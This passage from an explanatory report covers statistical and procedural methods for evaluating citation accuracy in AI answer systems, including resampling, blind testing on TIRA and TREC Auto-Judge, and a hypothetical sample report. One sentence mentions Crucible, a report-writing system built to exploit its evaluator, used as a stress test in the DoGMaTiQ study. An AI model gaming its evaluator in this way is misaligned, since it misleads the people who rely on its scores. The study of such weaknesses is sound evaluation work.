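The correlation varies so much that evaluators need to estimate it from their own data. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project and 0.74 for math problems built from the same template. None of these figures measures the correlation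 between claims within a cited answer.

### Resampling whole questions

An evaluator can also get an interval without choosing a value for *ρ*. A program draws 40 answers at random from the original set, putting each one back before the next draw, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the support rate across all the claims in the drawn answers. After repeating this 10,000 times, it discards the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the rates, and the remaining range is the 95 percent interval. Resampling single claims would break up the answers and make the interval too narrow.

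Qiu measured how much this matters by repeatedly drawing 100 math problems from a larger pool whose true score was known. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, simple 95 percent intervals contained the true score 51 percent of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85 percent. With 20 templates, resampling reached 93 percent, and with 50 it reached 97 percent. The method needs a reasonable number of groups, so a report should state the number of questions as well as the number of claims. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same for any test with grouped questions.

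Very high scores on small samples need another method. If 20 out of 20 independent claims are supported, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, and every resample also gives 100 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval for independent items. In this example, that interval runs from 84 to 100 percent. In the paper's simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave reliable intervals for small samples of grouped items.

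To compare two systems, evaluators should give both the same questions and calculate the difference in their scores on each one. Miller points out that this removes some of the variation caused by hard and easy questions. If each system has a margin of 4.9 points and their scores on the same questions correlate at 0.5, the margin on the difference is 4.9 points. With separate sets of questions, the margin would be 7.0 points.

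### Blind evaluation on a shared platform

Even with a wide enough sample, designers can tune a system to the test. An outside organizer can prevent this by keeping the test hidden. TIRA, a platform for shared research tasks described by Fröbe and colleagues, does this by having developers upload their software instead of its answers. Each team packages its program with everything it needs to run. TIRA then runs the program on hidden questions in a closed environment with no internet connection, so it cannot pass the questions to anyone. The organizers score the output and decide when to release the results. They can also keep the software and run it later on new questions.

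The TREC Auto-Judge track uses TIRA to test automatic judges. Teams in other TREC tracks submit answers with citations, and the organizers remove the teams' names. Developers then use their judges to score the answers before human assessments are available, so they cannot fit the judges to those assessments. In the 2026 round, according to TREC Auto-Judge, the organizers released the answers on August 26 and accepted judges until October 14, with human assessments due after the TREC conference. Dietz, Farzi and colleagues proposed in *TREC Auto-Judge* that researchers then use the winning judge whenever they cannot get human assessments.

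The reliability of hidden labels depends on their source. In one task of the pilot round, the official support scores came from a judge built on Llama 3.3. Farzi and colleagues ran the same support prompt with Llama 3.1, and the resulting ranking of systems had a Kendall's *τ* of only 0.47 with the official one, meaning that roughly a quarter of system pairs were in opposite orders. They attribute the gap to the different Llama version and a different way of combining verdicts. Even close agreement between the two rankings would not show that either matches human judgments. For its 2027 tracks, TREC requires organizers who plan automatic scoring to explain how they will validate it, and correlation with past system rankings is not enough.

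TIRA's closed environment does not suit a product that searches the live web, and few companies would upload a commercial model to it. Another arrangement keeps both the company's and the evaluators' material confidential. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way, using unreleased prompts. NIST also tests models on hidden data, but its *FAQs* list quantum dots, genomics and video as the first subjects, not citations.

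### What secrecy costs

When organizers keep test data secret, outsiders cannot find out whether the answer key is faulty, like the database of Ukrainian statutes, or whether the questions are unlike those of real users. Secrecy also limits further research. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, asked the organizers of a test they had entered to release the hidden answers so that they could run more experiments.

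Publishing everything has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, and a judge from another model family addresses a different problem.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the questions, answers, saved pages and verdicts | Wrong labels and favorable definitions | Designers can tune later versions to the test, and new models may see it in training |
| Hide the test on a shared platform | Tuning to the test and training on it | Outsiders cannot check the labels or the choice of questions |
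| Use a judge from another model family | Errors that the system and judge share because they use related models | Errors common to both families, and tuning by designers who have access to the judge |

*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the last safeguard against Crucible, the report-writing system built to exploit its evaluator. Its automatic answer keys resisted circularity when the researchers used Claude instead of Llama and tied every fact to a source document. This finding covers both measures together, so changing the model alone may not be enough. The evaluation was still not equivalent to human assessment, as its ranking of systems had a *τ* of only 0.505 with a fully manual ranking.

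Organizers can hide the test during a round, use a judge unrelated to the systems, and publish the material afterwards. Each round then needs new questions and new human labels. Farzi and colleagues estimate that a large TREC campaign costs tens of thousands of dollars.

### A sample report

Lantern is a hypothetical system that answers questions about building regulations. Its designers froze version 3.2 on March 2. An outside statistician drew 50 questions at random from those users asked in February, then collected the answers and saved the cited pages on March 3. Two people who did not know which system had written each claim judged the claims against the saved pages. The claims included 200 test items, half supported by their source and half with one detail altered so that the source no longer supported them.

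| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 10 of 50 (20%) | 11–33% |
| Resolution rate | 480 of 500 citations (96%) | 93–99% |
| Citation precision | 400 of 500 citations (80%) | 74–86% |
| Citation recall | 340 of 400 claims (85%) | 79–91% |
| Nuggets covered in the 40 answers | 90 of 150 (60%) | 50–70% |
| Supported test items that judges accepted | 96 of 100 | 90–98% |
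| Altered test items that judges rejected | 90 of 100 | 83–94% |

The intervals for resolution, precision, recall and nuggets assume a correlation of 0.2 within each answer. A real report would resample whole questions instead.

Of the 60 claims that failed, 30 were rejected by the judges, 20 had no citation, and 10 cited only pages that were dead or behind a paywall. If all 10 of those pages supported their claims, recall would be 87.5 percent. Correcting for the judges' two error rates is possible only for the 370 claims they read, and would put recall at about 88 percent. The altered details in the test items may be easier to notice than a system's natural mistakes, so the judges may miss a larger share of errors than their test results suggest.

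A single score would discard most of this information. Lantern's resolution, precision and recall average 87 percent, as do those of Beacon, another invented system.

| Measure | Lantern | Beacon |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate | 96% | 99% |
| Citation precision | 80% | 97% |
| Citation recall | 85% | 65% |
| **Average** | **87%** | **87%** |
| Questions declined | 20% | 2% |

Beacon's citations are almost always useful, but about a third of its claims lack support. Lantern supports more of its claims, but one in five of its citations does not help, and it declines to answer ten times as many questions.

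Real systems can differ in the same way. In the test that Michaels and Johnson entered, Claude Opus 4.7 cited only documents that the organizers had marked as relevant, but a model judge found that those documents supported just 53 percent of its claims. A simpler pipeline built on the open model Gemma 4 scored 77 and 74 percent on the same two measures. The two systems' averages are almost equal, at 76 and 75 percent, but Claude's share of unsupported claims was nearly twice as high. The support figures come from one uncalibrated judge and 47 questions, so their exact levels are uncertain.
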